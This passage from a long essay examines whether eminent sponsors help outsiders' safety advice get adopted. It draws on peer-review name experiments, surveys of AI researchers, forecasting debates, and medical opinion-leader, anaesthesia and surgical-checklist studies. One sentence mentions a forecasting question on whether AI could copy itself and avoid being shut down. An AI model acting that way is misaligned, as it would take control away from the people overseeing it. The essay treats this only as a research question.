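| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

The share of reviewers advising rejection was 43 percentage points lower for the Smith version than for the Inoua version. So at least 43 in every 100 reviewers would have given different advice if they had seen the other name. This matters to an author because a paper that survived the first round at this journal had a 93% chance of being published.

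Reviewers also gave Smith's version higher marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate, even though the figures were the same. Flattery is an unlikely explanation, because the reviews were anonymous and few of the reviewers can have known Smith personally. Huber and colleagues found no evidence that experience protected reviewers, since those with many citations of their own were about as susceptible as those with few.

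Smith's name had a modest effect on whether people would read the paper, which might be a defensible use of a famous name, but a much larger effect on what they thought of it afterwards. When the invitation named Smith, 39% of those who replied agreed to review the paper, compared with 31% when it named nobody and 29% when it named Inoua.

Some of this may have been sensible. A reviewer who can't check every step of a model has reason to trust it more if a Nobel laureate built it. But the name should count for less once the reviewer has read the paper. It's also unclear which reviewers were wrong, since nobody knows what verdict the paper deserved. The reviewers who saw no name may have been too harsh, in which case those who saw Smith's name judged the paper more accurately.

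The experiment used one paper and one pair of names, and the names may have differed in more than fame, since some reviewers may have guessed at Inoua's age or background. More importantly for outside advice, both authors were economists. The experiment compared an eminent insider with an obscure one, whereas AI researchers who read Bostrom were reading an eminent outsider. AI researchers probably aren't immune to a bias this strong, but the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a philosopher's name.

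Reviewers who saw Inoua's name in the invitation and still agreed to review the paper were milder than those who learned the name only later. Among them, Inoua's version no longer did significantly worse than the anonymous one. People who choose to open an unknown author's safety report are probably also friendlier than the rest of the field, so the replies an outsider gets may be a poor guide to how everyone else would react.

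The nearest evidence from computer science is weaker. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 papers at 71 leading computer science conferences, some of which hide authors' names from reviewers. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers where reviewers could see the names, even after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. But the conferences weren't randomly assigned to show or hide names, and those that hide them may also be more welcoming to newcomers in other ways.

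In *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers’ Willingness to Review*, Huber and colleagues recommend that finance journals hide authors' names, though they say this won't solve everything. An AI company could easily do the same with outside safety reports by removing the names before its engineers read them. The engineers would lose a clue about which authors are competent, but the company could keep the names and consider them when deciding how to act on the engineers' verdicts.

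### What happened to fields whose stars died

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for a similar pattern in biomedicine. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, half of them at 61 or younger. They then followed 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived.

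After a star died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within about five years the extra papers had made up for the missing ones. They came mostly from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. If citations are a fair measure, they were also unusually good. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ended up among the 1% most cited, while their output in the less cited half hardly changed.

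The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal research grants, and only another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge famous scientists in their own field. This fits their finding that outsiders entered mainly when the star had been especially eminent. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a more heavily cited star, compared with about 4% for the other stars, which could be chance. Former collaborators may also have continued to discourage newcomers, since outsiders tended to publish less where those collaborators held influential positions.

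A famous researcher who sponsors one approach to AI safety may get it considered but put off people who have a different approach. Outsiders who recruit such a person might get their own recommendation adopted but make it harder for the next group of outsiders to get theirs adopted. Nobody has shown that this happens in AI safety, but people who look for eminent supporters rarely mention the risk.

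The parallel with outside advice is loose, though. The outsiders in this study were mostly life scientists from neighbouring subfields, who had far more in common with the star than a philosopher has with an engineer. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants, and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. They also warn against applying the results to sciences organised differently, such as particle physics, where a few huge teams do most of the research. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are more like those teams than like a typical biology laboratory.

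The study also does not support Planck's claim as he put it. The newcomers drew on more recent work and cited the star less, but they did not generally overturn the star's findings. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier researchers looked for evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas, and found little. So there may be less reason than Planck thought to give up on persuading a field's senior people.

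### Which safety texts AI researchers liked

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked machine-learning researchers to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. They picked the researchers at random from people with papers at three leading conferences. About 28 took part, and each rated every item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into a rough overall ranking.

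| Overall place | Author | Background at the time | Order of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Machine-learning professor | 2nd |
| 2 | Vael Gates | Not an AI researcher; had interviewed about 100 of them | 6th |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | Professor working on language models | 1st |
| 4 | John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI | 7th |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | Berkeley professor and textbook author | 1st |
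| 6 | Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | 5th |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at a philanthropic funder | 4th |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher at the same funder | 3rd |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material written by and for people like themselves. The participants' comments are consistent with this. Many wanted to hear from AI researchers, and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk. They asked for evidence from real systems instead of speculation.

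But the order doesn't follow eminence. Russell, by far the best-known academic on the list, came fifth, behind the much younger Steinhardt. A preference for famous people explains this less well than Rogers's idea that people listen to someone similar to themselves. Bowman even named the intended audience in the title of his piece, which called on more language researchers to take an interest in safety.

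Gates's second place is harder to explain by status of any kind. The talk reported what AI researchers had said when Gates put the arguments for AI risk to them, so the audience heard from colleagues even though Gates was not one. An outsider without a sponsor could copy this approach. However, some participants may just have been polite, because Gates had been emailing them and had not yet paid them. Gates doubted this, since they had been quite happy to criticise.

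The content of the pieces may matter more than who wrote them. One reader pointed out that some of the better-liked pieces had less about the danger of extinction, while the unpopular ones by Cotra and Carlsmith were perhaps the most direct about it. Steinhardt's series was largely about how AI systems change in kind as they get bigger, which most machine-learning researchers could accept without changing their plans. Carlsmith argued in a talk that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Someone who preferred Steinhardt to Carlsmith might have done so because Steinhardt is a professor and Carlsmith a philosopher, or because Steinhardt's claim was uncontroversial and Carlsmith's was alarming.

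The difference in ratings is also small. When people rated how much they liked each item, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4. By one reader's rough calculation, a gap at least that large would turn up 29% of the time even if there were no real difference. Everyone also read the items in the same order, with the authors' names showing, so Carlsmith's ratings may have been lower because his item came straight after Steinhardt's. Nobody asked whether an item had changed people's minds, and people can easily like a text that doesn't require them to change anything.

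### Readings assigned at random

Field's survey of AI experts avoided some of these problems by giving each person one short text chosen at random. The 111 respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Those who continued read their text and rated the statements again. One of the four texts was an excerpt from Russell's essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which had come fifth for Gates and Burns. The others were an old warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk.

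Readers considered Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing of the four, but Field found no statistically significant differences in their reactions to the passages. Readers' beliefs shifted slightly towards concern after the reading, but this shift was not statistically significant either. Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews are hard to change.

That may be true, but the survey was unlikely to detect a subtle effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If their ratings of the passages were as spread out as their answers to the other questions, a comparison of two passages would reliably detect only a gap of about one point or more on the five-point scale. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, and an expert is unlikely to change a long-held view of AI in that time.

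We cannot attribute Russell's lead to his name either. His passage was the only one of the four by a leading AI researcher, but it was also a sober summary of the alignment problem, while Aschenbrenner's was meant to stir emotion. One respondent complained that a passage was "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". That respondent would presumably have disliked it even with Russell's name on it.

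Field suspects that experts are sceptical mostly because they don't know the arguments. Field's abstract misleadingly states that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the full results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and another 16% or so knew a little about it. The experts who knew it better were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

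### Conversations and long arguments

A conversation seems to do more than a short text. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, explained two arguments for thinking that advanced AI could be dangerous, and discussed their objections. Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of them, and 82 replied. Gates reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new in their work.

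If those answers are accurate, they are evidence against the strict view that experts accept an outside warning only when an eminent insider backs it. Gates was not an AI researcher or eminent in AI, yet around 40 researchers said a single conversation had changed their beliefs in some lasting way. About a dozen had also taken some action.

But the questions were easy to answer yes to. Gates asked only for a yes or no, and a person could truthfully say yes after learning a new term or becoming more sceptical. Some may have wanted to please an interviewer they had enjoyed talking to. There was also no comparison group of researchers who had spent the hour discussing something else. Field found almost no change, partly because comparing people's answers before and after is a stricter test than asking them whether they had changed. Strangely, none of the people who reported a new action at work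 had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment.

Gates also looked for ways to predict who would show a lasting effect. The only useful sign was whether people had said during the interview that it had changed their mind about something. Neither how sympathetic they had been to the arguments nor when they expected highly capable AI to arrive predicted a lasting effect.

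Gates found that researchers who thought the arguments invalid had less-cited work, on average, and came from lower-ranked universities than those who thought them valid. These figures conflict with Hobbhahn's impression, from his own conversations, that eminent academics are the most dismissive. Age made little difference. Gates checked dozens of relationships without correcting for the number of checks, so a few would have looked strong by chance. Even so, outsiders have no good reason to assume that a distinguished researcher will be hostile.

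Researchers who considered working on alignment wanted to know which projects were close to their existing work. A famous supporter or a better philosophical argument would not provide that information.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran an eight-week discussion among 22 people who disagreed about AI. The 11 on the concerned side all had expertise in the subject. Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and the other two were experts in the field. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would bring their forecasts closer together. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31.

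| Median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so neither ignorance nor lack of effort explains the gap between them. Forecasts changed only slightly, and not all of that change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

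The sceptics didn't move, which counts against Field's suggestion that they would worry more if they knew the arguments. It also counts against the view that credentials are enough, because the concerned side had nearly all of them. But superforecasters may not see AI experts as peers. They have reputations of their own to rely on, and they tended to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps. The study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community had also recommended the concerned experts, which may have made those experts' agreement with one another less impressive.

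The most interesting result for sponsorship is that participants on both sides expected trusted colleagues to influence them. Of the questions that might change their minds by 2030, one of the most informative was whether their own peers would change theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably because people would infer that colleagues whose reasoning they trust had seen surprising new evidence, though some might just want to fit in. However, these colleagues did not have to be famous, and the participants were predicting their own reactions, which people often do badly.

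The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. One strong question was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. People who disagreed this much about AI apparently disagreed about many other things, such as how fast the world usually changes.

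### An experiment that would settle more

None of these studies of AI researchers separates the effect of the author from the effect of the message, and neither does comparing Bostrom's reception with Russell's. Gates's interviews had only one interviewer, and the forecasters debated all the issues at once. Even a survey of ten thousand people would have this problem if each author were paired with a different text.

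No published study appears to have changed only the name on an AI safety text. When someone suggested swapping the names on the readings, Gates replied that there probably wouldn't be the time, money or access to researchers, and that it was already fairly safe to say that status matters. Status probably does matter, but the readings are poor evidence for it, since Russell had more status than the writers whose readings did better than his.

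Smith and Inoua's method would work well here because it doesn't require lying to participants. Two AI researchers and two philosophers, one eminent and one little-known in each field, could together write a safety recommendation that all four endorse. AI researchers would then receive the same text with one of the four names or no name, chosen at random. Their answers would separate three things that Russell's career combines.

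- *Standing within AI.* If the eminent AI researcher's version does better than the unknown AI researcher's, reputation helps even between members of the same field.
- *Belonging to the field.* If the unknown AI researcher's version does better than the unknown philosopher's, readers favour their own kind.
- *Fame from elsewhere.* If the eminent philosopher's version does as well as the eminent AI researcher's, outsiders need a famous supporter but not one from AI.

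The experiment should measure actions as well as opinions. For example, the text could recommend a particular safety test and include the code to run it, and the organisers could count how many readers ran the test within six months. Suppose 30% would run it if the text carried no name, and 45% if it carried the eminent AI researcher's name. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the organisers would need about 160 people for each version, or 800 in all. At Field's response rate of one in ten, they would need to contact about 8,000. If the effect were as large as the effect of Smith's name on rejections, about 50 people per version would be enough.

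A further step would show whether a famous name makes people judge a recommendation better or just defer to it. The four authors could write ten recommendations, each predicting that a certain test will expose a flaw in a widely used model. After the readers had responded, the organisers would run all ten tests. If Merton was right that people read eminent scientists more carefully, the eminent name should increase support mainly for the recommendations whose predictions were correct. If readers are just deferring, support should rise by about the same amount for all ten. This version would need many more people, but AI companies could run it among their own staff.

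Even a perfect experiment of this kind would test only the effect of a sponsor's name. A sponsor can also answer questions over lunch, hire a student or raise the subject again next month. Medical researchers have come closer to testing all of this in trials where they asked clinicians whom colleagues already trusted to promote a new practice in their own hospitals.

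## From agreement to practice in medicine

In 1986 a Canadian consensus statement urged doctors to perform fewer caesarean sections and to let more women with a previous caesarean attempt a vaginal birth. When researchers surveyed Ontario's obstetricians, at least 87% knew of the advice and more than 80% agreed with it. A third said it had changed their practice. But hospital records showed many more caesareans than the obstetricians reported, and the overall rate had kept rising at nearly the same pace.

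The backing of the profession's national leaders apparently won agreement with this advice but changed little in delivery rooms. Lomas (1993), in *Retailing Research*, found few if any evaluations in which a practice guideline had clearly changed what doctors did, although the American Medical Association had by then listed more than 1,200 guidelines. So medical researchers began to test whether a trusted colleague in the same hospital could change practice where a national statement had not.

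### Trials of local opinion leaders

In these trials, a local opinion leader is a clinician whom colleagues name as credible and whom researchers recruit to promote a practice. The researchers usually find them by sending everyone in a hospital a questionnaire about whom they learn from and respect. In *Local opinion leaders*, Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) reviewed 24 randomised trials for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. They accepted only objective measures, such as what doctors had prescribed, and not doctors' own reports of following the guideline.

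For each trial they calculated how much more compliance had improved with an opinion leader than without one:

improvement = (difference between the groups afterwards) − (difference between the groups beforehand)

Flodgren and colleagues found a median improvement in compliance of 10.8 percentage points across the 18 trials with usable figures. The middle half of the results lay between 3.5 and 14.6 points. An improvement of 11 points would mean, for example, that compliance rose from 50% to 65% in hospitals with opinion leaders and from 50% to 54% in the others. They had moderate certainty in this finding and compared it with the results of other Cochrane reviews.

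| Way of promoting a practice | Median improvement, in percentage points | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Local opinion leaders, alone or with other measures | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 (middle half) |
| Educational visits to clinicians | 5.6 | 3.0 to 9.0 (middle half) |
| Audit and feedback | 4.3 | 0.5 to 16 (middle half) |
| Printed educational materials | 2 | 0 to 11 (full range) |

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of opinion leaders, because most of them had help from reminders, lectures or feedback. In five trials, both groups received the same help and only one also had an opinion leader. The median improvement in those trials was 7.1 points, and the middle half of the results ranged from −1.4 to 19. A sponsor of this kind probably changes what people do, but if half the doctors in a hospital already follow a guideline, a typical opinion leader might raise that to around 60%.

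The trials also tested an easier task than the one facing Bostrom's sponsors. Opinion leaders were promoting practices that medical authorities already recommended, and none had to persuade clinicians to take advice from someone outside medicine. In all but one trial, they taught members of their own profession.

An opinion leader's name alone does not seem to be enough to change what doctors do. In three trials, opinion leaders only signed summaries of the evidence, which the researchers faxed to each patient's doctor. Two of the trials found no effect, and the third also used patient education and reminders, which may explain its better result. In the economists' experiment, by contrast, Vernon Smith's name greatly changed reviewers' verdicts on a paper. Unlike a reviewer, who can act on a favourable impression just by giving a different verdict, a doctor has to remember the advice with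 each new patient.

The persuasive person does not always have to be local. In a trial on colon cancer, a visiting expert lectured both groups on how many lymph nodes to examine. Practice improved greatly in both, and the local opinion leaders who followed added little, perhaps because there was not much left to improve.

Soumerai, McLaughlin and Gurwitz (1998) found in *Effect of Local Medical Opinion Leaders on Quality of Care* that the content of the advice mattered too. Opinion leaders and feedback increased the use of aspirin and beta-blockers, which are cheap and fairly safe, among heart attack patients. They did not increase the use of clot-dissolving drugs in elderly patients, which save lives but can cause fatal bleeding. The doctors may have been right to hesitate, since nearly two thirds of the eligible patients who did not get these drugs were over 85, had other severe illnesses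 or had arrived late. The use of lidocaine, an outdated treatment, fell by about half in hospitals both with and without an opinion leader, which Soumerai and colleagues attribute to changes in medical knowledge and hospital protocols. Doctors can evidently change their practice without a local sponsor, though eminent cardiologists elsewhere may have helped to discredit the drug.

Flodgren and colleagues could not say whether opinion leaders make patients healthier, because few trials measured this and the certainty of the evidence was very low. The best result came from Argentina and Uruguay, where teams of three to six birth attendants in each hospital spent 18 months promoting better care during delivery. Heavy bleeding after birth fell by 45%, but the teams used several methods at once. In other trials, opinion leaders made little or no difference to whether rectal cancer came back or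 whether mothers breastfed. No trial reported what the opinion leaders cost.

### Births after a caesarean section

In 1991, Jonathan Lomas, a health researcher at McMaster University, and his colleagues published one of the trials on the caesarean advice that Ontario's obstetricians had accepted but hardly followed. They randomly divided 16 community hospitals, with 76 doctors in total, into three groups. Doctors in the control group had only the published guideline. Doctors in the audit and feedback group also learned how their own practice compared with it. In the third group, doctors named an influential colleague, who then taught them about the guideline.

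After two years the researchers reviewed the charts of all 3,552 women in the study who had previously had a caesarean. Audit and feedback had made no difference. Where an opinion leader had taught the doctors, the rates of attempted labour and vaginal birth were 46% and 85% higher than in the control group. These are relative increases from a low starting point. Flodgren and colleagues put the absolute gap between the opinion leader and audit groups at about 15 percentage points. Women in the opinion leader group also left hospital sooner, and the researchers found no harm attributable to the change.

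This is strong evidence against the strict view that a field changes its practice only after a rule or an accident. All three groups had the same guideline, and no disaster or new law affected only one of them. Canada's malpractice insurer for doctors had told its members in 1989 it would treat the guideline as the standard of care in lawsuits, and Lomas reports that doctors are said to take its bulletins very seriously. But the control group presumably received the same bulletins.

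Paying doctors seems to have changed their practice less than a colleague's influence did. Alberta and Quebec paid doctors a bonus for letting women with a previous caesarean attempt labour, and Lomas found little evidence that this had much effect. This was not a randomized trial, though, and the bonuses may have been too small.

The trial was less precise than 3,552 charts would suggest. Lomas and colleagues assigned hospitals to the three groups but analysed individual patients, which Flodgren and colleagues count as an error. Women in the same hospital share doctors, habits and facilities, so each additional chart from that hospital adds less information than a chart from a new one. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample by a "design effect":

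design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per hospital, about 222, and ρ measures how alike patients in the same hospital are. If ρ were only 0.02, the design effect would be 5.4, and the 3,552 charts would contain as much information as about 655 independent ones. An effect as large as 85% could still be distinguished from chance, but the true effect might be much smaller.

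An effective opinion leader can spread advice before anyone has fully assessed it. The trial measured whether doctors followed the advice, which later became more controversial. In the United States, the share of women giving birth vaginally after a caesarean rose to about 28% in 1996, then fell below 10% over the next decade as doctors worried about ruptured wombs and lawsuits.

Lomas's later paper also contains a counterexample to the strict view of sponsors. In Switzerland, a campaign of newspaper, radio and television debates reduced high rates of hysterectomy. Some doctors may have supported it, but the pressure came through the public. Lomas notes that doctors give community groups little credibility, so such groups may do better by trying to persuade patients rather than doctors.

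### Semmelweis and his supporters

People who feel that experts are ignoring them often cite Ignaz Semmelweis. In 1847 he was an assistant at a maternity clinic in Vienna where far more mothers died of childbed fever than at the midwives' clinic next door. He concluded that medical students were carrying matter from corpses on their hands, and made them wash in a solution of chlorinated lime. The share of mothers who died fell from about 18% in April to around 2% by the summer.

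Historians, among them the surgeon Sherwin Nuland, have corrected much of the legend that Semmelweis was a lone genius whom an arrogant profession refused to hear. He was himself an obstetrician, and three of Vienna's most eminent doctors supported him: the pathologist Carl von Rokitansky, the physician Josef Škoda and the dermatologist Ferdinand von Hebra, who announced the discovery in print within months. Semmelweis did not publish a full account until 1861, and afterwards he called critics murderers. He also could not explain how the matter caused disease, and his claim that it caused every case went further than many colleagues thought his evidence allowed.

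Semmelweis had three sponsors, none of them an obstetrician, and he failed to change most of Europe's maternity wards. This fits the idea that a sponsor needs standing in the field that has to change, but his delay in publishing and his insults explain the failure at least as well. In his own clinic he did not need a sponsor, because he could order the students to wash their hands, and deaths fell whether or not they believed him.

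### How anaesthesia became safer

The changes in anaesthesia began with an outsider, Jeffrey Cooper, a biomedical engineer who joined the anaesthesia department of the Massachusetts General Hospital in 1972. Cooper (2007), in *The APSF*, recalls that he had not learned to see the usual practices as normal. A young anaesthetist showed him around the operating rooms and pointed out what was wrong with them.

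Cooper and his colleagues borrowed a method called critical-incident analysis from the study of aviation accidents. They asked staff to describe occasions when a mistake or a fault had harmed a patient or could have, and then looked for patterns. In 1978 they reported on 359 preventable incidents from 47 interviews. Human error accounted for 82% and equipment failure for 14%. The incidents included breathing tubes coming loose and people picking up the wrong syringe. By including near misses, Cooper could study many more cases than if he had waited for deaths, which were rare in any one hospital.

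Several well-connected insiders then helped spread the findings. Cooper's head of department, Richard Kitz, lectured on them at the Royal College of Anaesthetists in Britain. Cecil Gray, an eminent professor there, said they warranted an international meeting. Kitz and Cooper organised it with Ellison Pierce, who became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists in October 1983.

Pierce was the main sponsor, and he needed little convincing. A senior colleague had once assigned him a lecture on anaesthesia accidents, and he kept his notes for decades. According to APSF (2011), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, Pierce's department was also one of four in Cooper's early studies. Doctors may find it easier to accept an outsider's findings when some of the data are about their own patients.

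Pierce used his position to persuade the society to create a committee on patient safety. About 50 specialists came to the international meeting in Boston in 1984. In *Looking Back*, Pierce remembers "loud and strong" debate there, especially over monitoring equipment. He then set up the foundation with $100,000 from the society and matching gifts from two equipment makers. Its board included nurse anaesthetists and manufacturers, and its newsletter went to everyone who gave anaesthetics. The foundation asked Arthur Keats, who doubted that anyone could do credible research on safety, to set up its process for choosing which studies to fund. Cooper says they wanted him because he was a sceptic. Keats later wrote that he was surprised and pleased by how well it had worked.

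Anaesthetists were also under pressure from outside. The television programme *20/20* showed patients who died or suffered severe brain damage under anaesthesia. Cooper writes that many patients arriving for surgery the next day asked whether their anaesthetist would use an oxygen analyser, and that the honest answer was usually no. Malpractice insurance was becoming very expensive. According to *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021), Pierce and his allies were responding to an insurance crisis as well as a safety crisis. Pierce realised that making anaesthesia safer would solve both crises.

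Harvard's hospitals, whose malpractice insurer was worried about anaesthesia claims, published standards for monitoring patients in 1986. According to a letter by a member of the committee that wrote them, PSQH's *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*, the standards mostly required things that anaesthetists already did, such as staying in the room and checking blood pressure regularly. The committee left out pulse oximetry, which uses a clip on the finger to measure oxygen in the blood, because it expected influential older colleagues to resist. The disagreement over this almost split the committee.

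The committee had therefore softened its advice to get it adopted, as sponsors often do. Here the compromise seems to have been a first step towards stronger measures. The national society adopted its own monitoring standards later in 1986, and pulse oximetry and capnography soon became routine. Capnography measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out and shows whether a breathing tube has gone into the gullet by mistake, an accident that had long distressed Pierce.

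### What Pierce can take credit for

*Dr. Ellison Pierce, “Father of Modern Anesthesia-Safety Movement,” Dies at 82*, published by Becker's ASC, repeats a claim that Pierce's push for electronic monitoring cut deaths from anaesthesia from one in 10,000 patients to one in 200,000 within two years. This is hard to believe. Researchers would need reliable records of about two million operations to observe ten deaths at the lower rate, and hospitals took longer than two years to buy the monitors and learn to use them.

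Anaesthesia became much safer over the following decades. A review that APSF cites suggested that serious accidents fell more than fivefold after the monitoring standards came in, and malpractice claims also fell. But drugs, training and equipment were improving at the same time, and before-and-after comparisons of rare accidents depend on small numbers.

Even the effect of the monitors is uncertain. In 1993 Jakob Møller and colleagues reported randomly assigning 20,802 patients to have surgery with or without pulse oximetry. Staff with oximeters noticed low oxygen far more often, but their patients did not have significantly fewer complications. The trial was too small to show an effect on deaths from anaesthesia, because at a rate of 1 in 10,000 each group would have had about one death.

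Pierce deserves credit for the committee and the foundation, and probably for getting the specialty to treat accidents as something to study and prevent. Doctors in other specialties also faced sharply rising insurance costs in the 1980s, and many of their leaders campaigned mainly for limits on lawsuits. The costs gave anaesthetists a reason to act, and Pierce helped decide what they did. Cooper's evidence made this easier for him, and Cooper, not Pierce, was one of the six people who wrote the Harvard standards.

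Much of this history comes from the foundation and its founders, who have reason to think the foundation mattered. The foundation also promoted monitors while taking money from equipment makers, though the monitors could still be useful. The sources are less self-serving than they might be, because they give the engineer, Cooper, a large share of the credit. The American Society of Anesthesiologists later gave him its highest honour, so a sponsor does not always get the credit for an outsider's work.

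### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist was a more demanding test of whether a rule can change practice. The surgical team goes through its 19 items in three stages during an operation. Some are routine checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics. Others require people to talk. Team members introduce themselves, and the surgeon says what might go wrong.

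*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the introduction of a checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Complications fell by over a third and deaths by nearly half. Britain began a national programme within weeks. Ontario's health ministry announced that, from July 2010, hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a checklist. More than a third of the hospitals in a later study started using one in April 2010 alone. By that summer, hospitals across the province reported using one in at least 98% of operations.

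*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations in 101 hospitals, half from before the hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist and half from after.

| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% |
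| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, though the checklist may still have saved lives. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 lives in three months, which would be a large benefit for a few minutes of conversation per operation. But with this many operations, an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals would have been obvious.

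One possible explanation is that the first study overstated the checklist's benefit. It had no control group, and the staff it observed knew researchers were watching them. Urbach and colleagues noted that no randomised trial had yet shown a benefit. Researchers have since shown one in a randomised trial, according to PSNet's *Scaling Safety*, so the checklist probably can work.

The other explanation is that many teams in Ontario filled in the form without doing the checks on it. Each hospital measured its own compliance, often by having a nurse record whether the team had completed the list. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety, thought the true figure was unlikely to be anywhere near 100%. In a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations.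 Deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed, though this may be partly because teams skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

Ontario had a sponsor in Bryce Taylor, a former surgeon-in-chief of Toronto's largest hospital network and a co-author of the eight-hospital study, who advised the Canadian campaign for the checklist. Nearly all of the 101 hospitals also had some educational programme, but the province did not require teams to train together. If the problem was that teams treated the checklist as a formality, a distinguished national supporter and a rule had not been enough to prevent it.

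### Explaining why and showing how

Some hospitals did much better than others at getting surgical teams to use the checklist properly. For *Effective surgical safety checklist implementation* (2011), Conley, Singer and colleagues interviewed surgeons and the leaders in charge of introducing the checklist at five hospitals in Washington State. Where those leaders explained the reasons for the checklist and showed staff how to use it, adapting it as they went, surgical teams came to support it and used it thoroughly. Where leaders did neither, staff became frustrated, lost interest and eventually abandoned the checklist, even though the hospital required it.

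Five hospitals are too few to prove much, and people may describe a project's leaders more kindly once it has succeeded. Still, the finding helps explain why the faxes in the opinion leader trials achieved so little. A signature gives doctors a reason to trust advice but does not show them how to follow it. The leaders in Washington apparently succeeded by teaching, and Conley and colleagues do not suggest that these leaders had to be eminent.

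South Carolina's hospital association tried to offer this kind of help across the state through a voluntary programme of seminars, team training and coaches who visited operating rooms. Singer, Berry and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist*, report that 64 of the state's 65 surgical hospitals took part in at least one activity, but only 23 finished what they considered the active period.

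Deaths after surgery fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed the programme, according to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. But hospitals that finish a voluntary twelve-step programme are probably better run than those that drop out, and might have improved anyway. The result is encouraging, but it can't show that coaching succeeded where Ontario's rule had failed.

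Singer and colleagues also had observers watch operations. In about half of the operations, teams completed at least 80% of the checklist items. PSNet's *Relationship Between Operating Room Teamwork, Contextual Factors, and Safety Checklist* describes a study in which trained observers found that teams used the checklist as intended in only 3% of cases. Teams completed more of the checklist when the surgeon believed in it. The surgeon's attitude may have influenced the rest of the team, or teams that already worked well together may have had surgeons who were more open to the checklist.

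A surgeon interviewed by Conley and colleagues described an anaesthetist who used to get through entire operations without speaking, behind a screen he raised to about six feet. With the checklist, he had to speak to the surgeons at the start. A rule could have made him speak, but the conversation would be useful only if he mentioned his concerns about the patient and the surgeon listened, and no hospital could verify that from a completed form.

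The same is true of an AI company's report that it held a safety review before every release. An independent observer would have to attend the reviews to find out whether anyone raised a serious doubt.

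## Cases from aviation, physics, biology and nanotechnology

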